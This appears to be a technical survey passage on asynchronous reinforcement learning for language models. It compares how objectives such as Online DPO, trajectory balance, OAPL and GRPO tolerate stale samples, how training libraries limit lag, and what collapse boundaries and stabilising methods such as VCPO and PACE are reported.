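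The Arena-Hard scores from GPT-4o are an exception. The model trained with s = 10 scored 43.0 and the one with s = 1 scored 50.4, a gap well outside the confidence intervals, although the GPT-4 judge scored the same two models within two points of each other. Lanchantin and colleagues also chose each instruction-following model from the point in training where its validation reward was highest, which would hide any deterioration later in the run. In some runs they refreshed DPO's reference model together with the generator, so s controlled the age of the reference model as well as the age of the samples.

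The study supports the claim that DPO tolerates old samples, but it can't show how group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares, because Lanchantin and colleagues ran GRPO only on fresh samples. GRPO scores each answer against the average of a group, as RLOO does, and usually adds PPO's token-level ratio and clipping. The researchers point out that the proof behind PPO's ratio does not carry over to GRPO, because the proof relies on a separate advantage for each token, whereas GRPO gives a whole answer a single advantage.

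### Objectives built for old samples

Online DPO's tolerance was something of a bonus, since its designers did not build it for lag. Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, chose an objective specifically because it allows samples from any source. Trajectory balance comes from research on generative flow networks, which learn to produce objects with probabilities proportional to a given score. For language models, the loss on one answer is

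$$\left(\log Z(x)+\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y|x)}-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)^2$$

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the optimal policy's probabilities add up to one. The loss is zero for every answer exactly when the policy is π*, the same optimum as before. Z is unknown, so the researchers estimate log Z by averaging r/β − log(π/π_init) over a group of answers to the same prompt. The loss then measures how much the penalised reward varies within the group.

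With two answers per group, the gradient of this loss is proportional to CoPG's. An objective with no term for the old policy can therefore do well off-policy, at least with larger groups and plenty of recent data. Bartoldson and colleagues used around 20 answers per prompt to reduce noise.

Their system, TBA, keeps all but one of the GPUs generating answers for a shared buffer, from which the remaining GPU trains. They reused the summarisation task from Noukhovitch and colleagues' paper and took the comparison figures from it. With the 410M policy, TBA roughly matched the best on-policy results. Its win rate was 86%, against 85% for Online DPO, 86% for PPO and 82% for RLOO, all three trained on fresh samples. Perplexity was 1.14 for PPO and 1.13 for the rest. TBA was more clearly ahead on speed, running about five times as fast as asynchronous Online DPO on the same number of GPUs. But it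 also divides the GPUs differently and uses more answers per prompt, so the speedup can't be attributed to the objective alone. On GSM8K, the researchers report 1.8% higher accuracy and 1.5 times the speed.

Recent samples still mattered. For some prompts, the trainer draws answers from the latest transfer to the buffer, and for the rest it draws them by reward, whatever their age. The win rate was 80% when the recent share was 60%, 82% at 50%, and 67% at 40%. Old samples and high-reward samples increase together in this test, so age may not be the only cause of the drop. Still, the loss didn't work equally well with all data, even though it is valid for any data in theory. The version published at NeurIPS 2025 extends the experiments to the 7B model Qwen 2.5. There, Bartoldson and colleagues report gains over Online DPO and the GRPO variant Dr. GRPO, and high accuracy even as asynchrony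 grows.

Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, put the old policy back into the objective, but as an anchor instead of a correction. Their method, OAPL, looks for the policy that maximises reward minus a penalty for drifting from the generator's current weights. It minimises

$$\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y|x)}-\big(r(x,y)-\hat V(x)\big)\right)^2,\qquad \hat V(x)=\beta\log\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}e^{r(x,y_i)/\beta}$$

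where G is the number of answers sampled for the prompt. Suppose two of four answers are correct, correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, and β is 1. Then V̂ is about 0.62. The loss is lowest when correct answers are e^0.38 ≈ 1.46 times as likely as they were under the generator, and wrong ones e^−0.62 ≈ 0.54 times as likely. Each batch of old samples therefore carries a definite target, and the loss pulls the policy back if it overshoots. In the experiments, Ritter and colleagues used separate values of β in the two formulas. For maths they searched 0.01 and 0.001 in the loss, which permits far larger changes in a whole answer's probability than this example does.

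OAPL was tested by training a 4B Qwen3 model on competition maths, with the generator refreshed every 50 updates. Over three runs, it scored higher than GRPO on all three competition benchmarks, although GRPO had an importance correction and samples at most one update old. OAPL training also remained stable with a refresh every 100 updates. GRPO was not run at these longer lags, so the results show that OAPL can tolerate old samples, but not how much worse GRPO would have done with them.

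In the code experiment, a 14B model generated eight answers to each prompt in a fixed dataset and trained on them for about 400 updates. It then generated new answers to 4,000 prompts and trained on those for four passes. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, it matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, which other researchers had trained from the same starting model with a modified GRPO. OAPL used about 200,000 samples, compared with about 650,000 for DeepCoder. The comparison favours OAPL a little, because Ritter and colleagues reported the best of four checkpoints, chosen by their scores on the benchmark itself, and could not reproduce DeepCoder's published score of 60.6%.

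Both of OAPL's tests use rewards that a program can check, and neither includes RLHF's penalty for drifting from the starting model. OAPL limits each round's drift from the latest generator, but the drift can add up over many rounds. These experiments don't show how a learned reward model would score the resulting model's outputs.

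## How training frameworks adopted the method and control lag

The 2024 paper's clearest influence is on work at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). In *Tulu 3* (2024), Ai2's researchers cite Noukhovitch and colleagues for the asynchronous schedule they used to train models with PPO on tasks where a program can check the answer. Shengyi Huang, who worked on Cleanba and the 2024 paper, also worked on *Tulu 3*. As in Cleanba, the trainer keeps the lag at exactly one to make results easier to reproduce. It does this by always using the second-latest batch of samples. Ai2 used this setup to train a policy with 405 billion parameters, about 50 times the size of the largest model in Noukhovitch and colleagues' experiments.

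The implementation is in open-instruct, Ai2's training library. A year later, *DR Tulu* (2025) still used open-instruct for one-step asynchronous training and cited the same paper, although GRPO had by then replaced PPO. DR Tulu is an 8B model that answers research questions using tools. Its reward comes from scoring the final answer against rubrics that change during training, which is closer to RLHF than checking the answer to a maths problem.

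Ai2 moved further from the original design with *Olmo 3* (2025). Its generators switch to new weights in the middle of an answer and carry on, a technique from PipelineRL, a library developed at ServiceNow. Ai2 reports up to four times the speed on the same hardware, with no loss of accuracy. That figure measures the gain from not waiting for answers to finish, not the gain from asynchronous over synchronous training.

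Most of the 16 libraries in Hugging Face's March 2026 survey have no documented connection to the 2024 paper by Noukhovitch and colleagues. Hugging Face concluded that all 16 had independently arrived at the same design, with separate GPUs for generation and training and a buffer between them. That conclusion is too strong, since open-instruct's developers cite the 2024 paper, verl's developers say they borrowed from AReaL and three other systems, and the survey itself lists one of the libraries, ART, as synchronous.

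### OpenRLHF changes its schedule but not its objectives

OpenRLHF, which Noukhovitch and colleagues had cited as an example of a synchronous design, now has an asynchronous mode, although synchronous training is still the default. According to OpenRLHF's *Async Training & Partial Rollout*, the generator puts samples into a queue for the trainer. The default queue depth is one, which keeps the lag at about one step. A deeper queue can raise throughput but makes the samples older. Another option pauses the generator mid-answer, swaps in new weights and resumes, so the start of an answer can come from older weights than its end.

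The developers advise users to check first that a run converges in synchronous mode, because asynchrony can hide problems that other settings cause. They recommend against asynchronous training for small models, short answers and sparse rewards, where old samples are more likely to do harm. They also see little point in it for small runs on one machine, where little time is lost to waiting. Most of the 2024 experiments fit that description and still matched synchronous quality at a lag of one, so the advice against these uses looks cautious, at least for Online DPO.

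OpenRLHF doesn't offer Online DPO. Its *RL Training Guide* lists PPO, RLOO, GRPO, a GRPO variant called Dr. GRPO, and two forms of REINFORCE++, which resembles PPO without the second network. OpenRLHF groups ordinary DPO with its supervised methods. It therefore has the asynchronous schedule but not the objective that had worked best with old samples. Its RLOO does include PPO's clipping, much like Proximal RLOO from the 2024 paper.

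### Queues, new weights and old samples

The depth of the queue determines how far generation can run ahead of training. A queue that holds one batch gives the one-step overlap of the 2024 method. Nine of the libraries in Hugging Face's survey allow several batches, which smooths out the effect of uneven answer lengths, but each sample may then wait through several updates. PipelineRL sets no limit on the queue and relies on checking each sample's age.

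The generator can receive new weights in several ways. It can stop taking new prompts and finish its current answers first, which wastes no tokens but can take as long as the longest answer. It can also abort the answers and resubmit the partial text under the new weights. PipelineRL instead swaps all the weights between two tokens, with a pause of roughly 1–10 milliseconds, and every answer continues from where it was.

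Suppose an answer takes as long to generate as four trainer updates. If the generator keeps the same weights throughout, every token is four updates old when the answer is finished. If it loads new weights after each update, the four quarters of the answer are four, three, two and one updates old, an average lag of 2.5 updates.

The later tokens aren't quite what the new weights would have produced from scratch, though, because Olmo 3's generators keep the intermediate results that the old weights computed for earlier tokens. Recomputing them would take time. The generators described in *Motif 3* (2026), a report on another language model, also keep these results. The importance ratio still works for such mixed answers if the system records each token's probability when generating it.

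Frameworks limit the effects of lag in three main ways, and many combine them:

- They label each sample with the version of the weights that produced it, and discard samples that are too old. This is simple but wastes the work of generating them.
- They limit the queue, so that samples can't get too old in the first place. The generator may then have to wait.
- They reweight old samples by the importance ratio, usually with a cap. This wastes nothing but makes the updates noisier.

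Motif 3's developers limit samples to an age of one update, discard older ones, make the trainer wait if the right batch isn't ready, and cap the importance ratio. The importance-ratio correction is optional in open-instruct, but NVIDIA's *Train with Async GRPO*, a guide to its NeMo-RL library, calls it "required for convergence", even though the guide's example limits samples to an age of one step. OpenRLHF recommends a correction when weights change partway through an answer. Its suggested version ignores any token whose ratio falls outside a set range, by default 0.5 to 5.

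### The settings compared

| Library | Setting | What it limits | Default or advice | Importance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open-instruct | `async_steps` | Steps that generation can run ahead | 1 by default, 8 in production | Optional extra correction, capped |
| AReaL | `max_head_offpolicyness` | Weight versions behind the current policy | Chosen by the user | Optional extra correction, capped at 5 |
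| PRIME-RL | `max_async_level` | Trainer steps behind | 2 by default | Capped for each token |
| verl, fully asynchronous | `staleness_threshold` | Old samples as a proportion | Below 1 advised | PPO's ratio; extra correction optional |
| TRL | `max_staleness` | Weight updates behind | Chosen by the user | PPO's clipped objective |

The frameworks' lag settings aren't directly comparable because they count different things. In verl, a threshold of 0.5 lets the generator produce up to 50% more samples than the trainer will use before the next refresh, minus any left over from the previous round. A threshold of 1 is roughly a one-step overlap. But the trainer can make several updates between refreshes, so even a threshold of 0 doesn't guarantee zero lag.

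Prime Intellect's *Async* explains PRIME-RL's default lag of two steps. One step would be enough to keep all the GPUs busy if generation and training took equally long. The second step leaves time to send weights over the internet, which is necessary because the company trains models on machines in different places.

Sources disagree about how AReaL and PRIME-RL handle unfinished answers. Hugging Face's survey says both let current requests finish before new weights arrive. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), Prime Intellect's own report, describes answers that span several versions of the weights, and credits AReaL and PipelineRL with popularising the technique. Answers that involve several requests may explain part of the difference, since the weights can change between requests. AsyncWebRL's *Async System Design*, which documents a system built on AReaL, adds that the software drops samples that exceed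 AReaL's age limit when it collects them.

TRL, Hugging Face's training library, was still synchronous at the time of the survey. It has since gained an experimental trainer, described in *Asynchronous GRPO*, that fills a queue with samples in the background, sends out new weights after a set number of steps and discards samples older than `max_staleness`. The developers intend to keep it minimal, and the standard GRPO trainer still alternates between generating samples and training on them. A related TRL trainer, described in *Async Distillation*, trains one model to imitate another on the same asynchronous schedule.

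In the 128-GPU runs compared for speed earlier, verl's developers also tested how much the threshold affects accuracy, using a 7B model trained on maths problems.

| Schedule | Time for 400 steps | Best accuracy on AIME 2024 | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous, colocated | 40h 48m | 35.7% | 29.6% |
| Threshold 0 | 25h 53m | 28.4% | 26.0% |
| Threshold 0.1 | 19h 59m | 35.4% | 29.8% |
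| Threshold 0.3 | 17h 20m | 34.7% | 28.7% |
| Threshold 0.5 | 17h 22m | 35.2% | 30.9% |

Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 saved no time, and accuracy did not decline steadily as the threshold rose. The run that carried over no old samples had the lowest accuracy, which suggests that differences between runs are large enough to hide a modest effect of lag.

A longer test supports this. *MOLT* (2026), which presents a small training framework, reports training a 1.5B model on 16 GPUs for 12,000 updates. This took 68.55 hours asynchronously and 164.77 hours synchronously, or 2.4 times as long. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks was 48.80% for the asynchronous run and 48.91% for the synchronous one, although it was measured halfway through, at 6,000 updates.

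### How much lag GRPO can bear

GRPO is now the common choice, so its limits matter more in practice than Online DPO's. The studies below all use maths or reasoning problems with checkable answers. They test whether training stays stable, but provide little evidence on whether old samples make a learned reward model easier to exploit.

In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the lag and the learning rate together. They trained Llama 3.2 models with 1B and 3B parameters on 7,500 competition maths problems, using GRPO with its usual ratio and clipping but no further correction. S is the number of updates between refreshes of the generator, like s in the 8B test of Online DPO. The table shows how many updates each run made before its reward suddenly collapsed. The results were the same for both models.

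| Learning rate | S = 8 | S = 16 | S = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | stable | 160 | 160 |
| 10⁻⁷ | stable | stable | 320 |

Every run was stable when S multiplied by the learning rate was 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ or less, and every run collapsed when it was 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more. The largest stable learning rate therefore falls roughly as 1/S.

When a run did collapse, the timing depended only on the learning rate: the number of updates multiplied by the rate was always 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. This agreement is less exact than it looks, because the researchers dated each collapse by the first refreshed generator that showed it. With S = 32, a collapse recorded at update 32 could have happened at any point in the first 32 updates.

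In Song and colleagues' explanation, the distance between the trainer's weights and the generator's can grow between refreshes at most in proportion to S times the learning rate. This limits the error that old samples add to each update. They prove the limit on the error under some smoothness conditions, but they have to assume that the errors keep pushing in the same direction, which makes the policy drift. Because the optimiser normalises the size of its steps, a drifting policy covers about the same distance per unit of learning rate, whatever S is. It collapses when it leaves the region where GRPO's objective is reliable.

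A lower learning rate may therefore only postpone the collapse. With S = 32, cutting the rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ delayed the collapse from update 32 to update 320. Only a further cut, to 8 × 10⁻⁸, made the 3B model stable, and that run was still stable after about 1,400 updates. Near the boundary between stable and unstable rates, there is little warning of a collapse. The researchers tracked the similarity between successive updates as a possible signal, but it rose only shortly before the reward fell.

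Suppose a team trains one of these Llama models with S = 4 and a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷. The product is 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, which should be stable. To save time, the team raises S to 16, which raises the product to 6.4 × 10⁻⁶, and the run should collapse after about 80 updates. Halving the learning rate lowers the product to 3.2 × 10⁻⁶, which is still unstable. The collapse now comes at about update 160, so a trial of 150 updates would look like a success. Halving the rate again restores stability, but each update now moves the policy only about a quarter as far as at first. If the run needs many more updates as a result, they could easily take more time than the longer interval saves.

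Some of these results carried over to Qwen3-8B. With S = 16, it again collapsed at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ and was stable at 10⁻⁷, but unstable runs lasted up to twice as long. Song and colleagues tested no interval shorter than eight, so they have no direct evidence about a lag of one. In their theory, stability depends on the average lag times the learning rate, and in their runs the boundary was between about 1.2 and 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. If the pattern extends to a constant lag of one, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the default in TRL's asynchronous trainer, would be just inside the stable region.

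### Taking smaller steps when a few samples dominate

In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adjust the learning rate during training with a method they call Variance Controlled Policy Optimization (VCPO). It weights each answer by its importance ratio, so a few answers can dominate an update. In a run on maths problems with samples up to ten updates old, this happened before the policy moved sharply away from the generator's and accuracy fell.

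VCPO measures the concentration by the effective sample size, and scales the learning rate η accordingly:

$$B_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},\qquad \eta_{\text{new}}=\eta\,\sqrt{\frac{B_{\text{eff}}/B}{\rho_{\text{fresh}}}}$$

where B is the number of answers in the batch, w_i is an answer's ratio, and ρ_fresh is the value of B_eff/B in ordinary on-policy training. For a hypothetical batch of four, suppose one answer has the ratio of 12.6 from the earlier example and the others have ratios of 1. The effective sample size is then only about 1.5. If ρ_fresh is 1, the learning rate for this update falls to about 61% of its usual value.

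The method also caps the ratios at 8 in the update itself. The baseline it subtracts from the rewards is a weighted average rather than a plain one, and it gives more weight to answers with large ratios and large gradients because they add the most noise. This makes each step take 19% longer and use 14% more memory.

With a lag limit of ten, VCPO brought Qwen2.5-7B to 71.6% on Math500 in 92.8 GPU-hours, compared with 72.0% in 134.4 GPU-hours for synchronous training. On a harder test, in which the model used tools to solve competition problems, training with only a cap on the ratio collapsed at a lag limit of two, while VCPO scored 27.8% on AIME 2025 and synchronous training 26.7%. Huang and colleagues report that VCPO was 2.5 times as fast on this task, but that compares 220 VCPO steps with 300 synchronous ones. Per step, it was about 1.8 times as fast.

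VCPO stayed stable even with a lag limit of 128, although the speed gains levelled off at a limit of ten. The timed runs lasted 220 to 400 steps. Since smaller updates can postpone a collapse, longer runs would be better evidence that VCPO prevents it.

### Lag from generation and lag from waiting

*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) splits a sample's lag into what builds up while the generator writes the answer and what builds up while the finished answer waits for the trainer. The answer in the earlier example had an average lag of 2.5 when it was finished. If it then waits through three more updates, its total lag is 5.5, more than half of it from waiting.

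Waiting is easier to avoid than stale answers. When the generator is faster than the trainer, finished answers pile up and get older without making training any faster. The PACE method discards some of them when the pool exceeds a target size. With a target of 100 answers and 125 in the pool, it aims to reject 20% and smooths this rate over time.

Discarding the oldest answers could bias training, because long answers take longer to generate and often belong to harder problems. PACE therefore counts waiting time in full but gives less weight to lag from generation if the policy's probabilities for the answer have barely changed. It checks this by recomputing the probabilities of the tokens written so far with newer weights and comparing them with the recorded ones.

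| Training of Qwen3-8B | Average accuracy on six maths benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Synchronous | 41.1% |
| Asynchronous, unfiltered | 36.3% |
| PACE, ranking by lag from generation only | 36.2% |
| PACE, ranking by total lag | 39.2% |
| PACE, full method | 41.3% |

These are the best checkpoints from the first 300 steps, so they would not show any later decline. In a timing test on six GPUs, a step took 97.0 seconds synchronously, 26.2 asynchronously and 28.2 with PACE. Li and colleagues report a smaller saving over a whole run, with PACE matching synchronous accuracy in 47% less GPU time. The gap in scores was wider in a tool-using task with a 4B model, where unfiltered asynchronous training reached 29.2%, synchronous training 45.1% and PACE 47.9%. Ranking by lag from generation alone still reached 44.2%, so much of the gain probably came from keeping the pool small.

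The PACE experiments also show that the collapse boundary depends on the setup. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the same set of problems as Song and colleagues, with a peak learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and samples up to eight updates old. They report slower early learning but no collapse over 400 steps. In Song and colleagues' study, the same model at the same learning rate collapsed by update 64, with an average lag of 7.5. The setups differ in clipping, among other things, so a combination of lag and learning rate that is safe in one may not be safe in the other.
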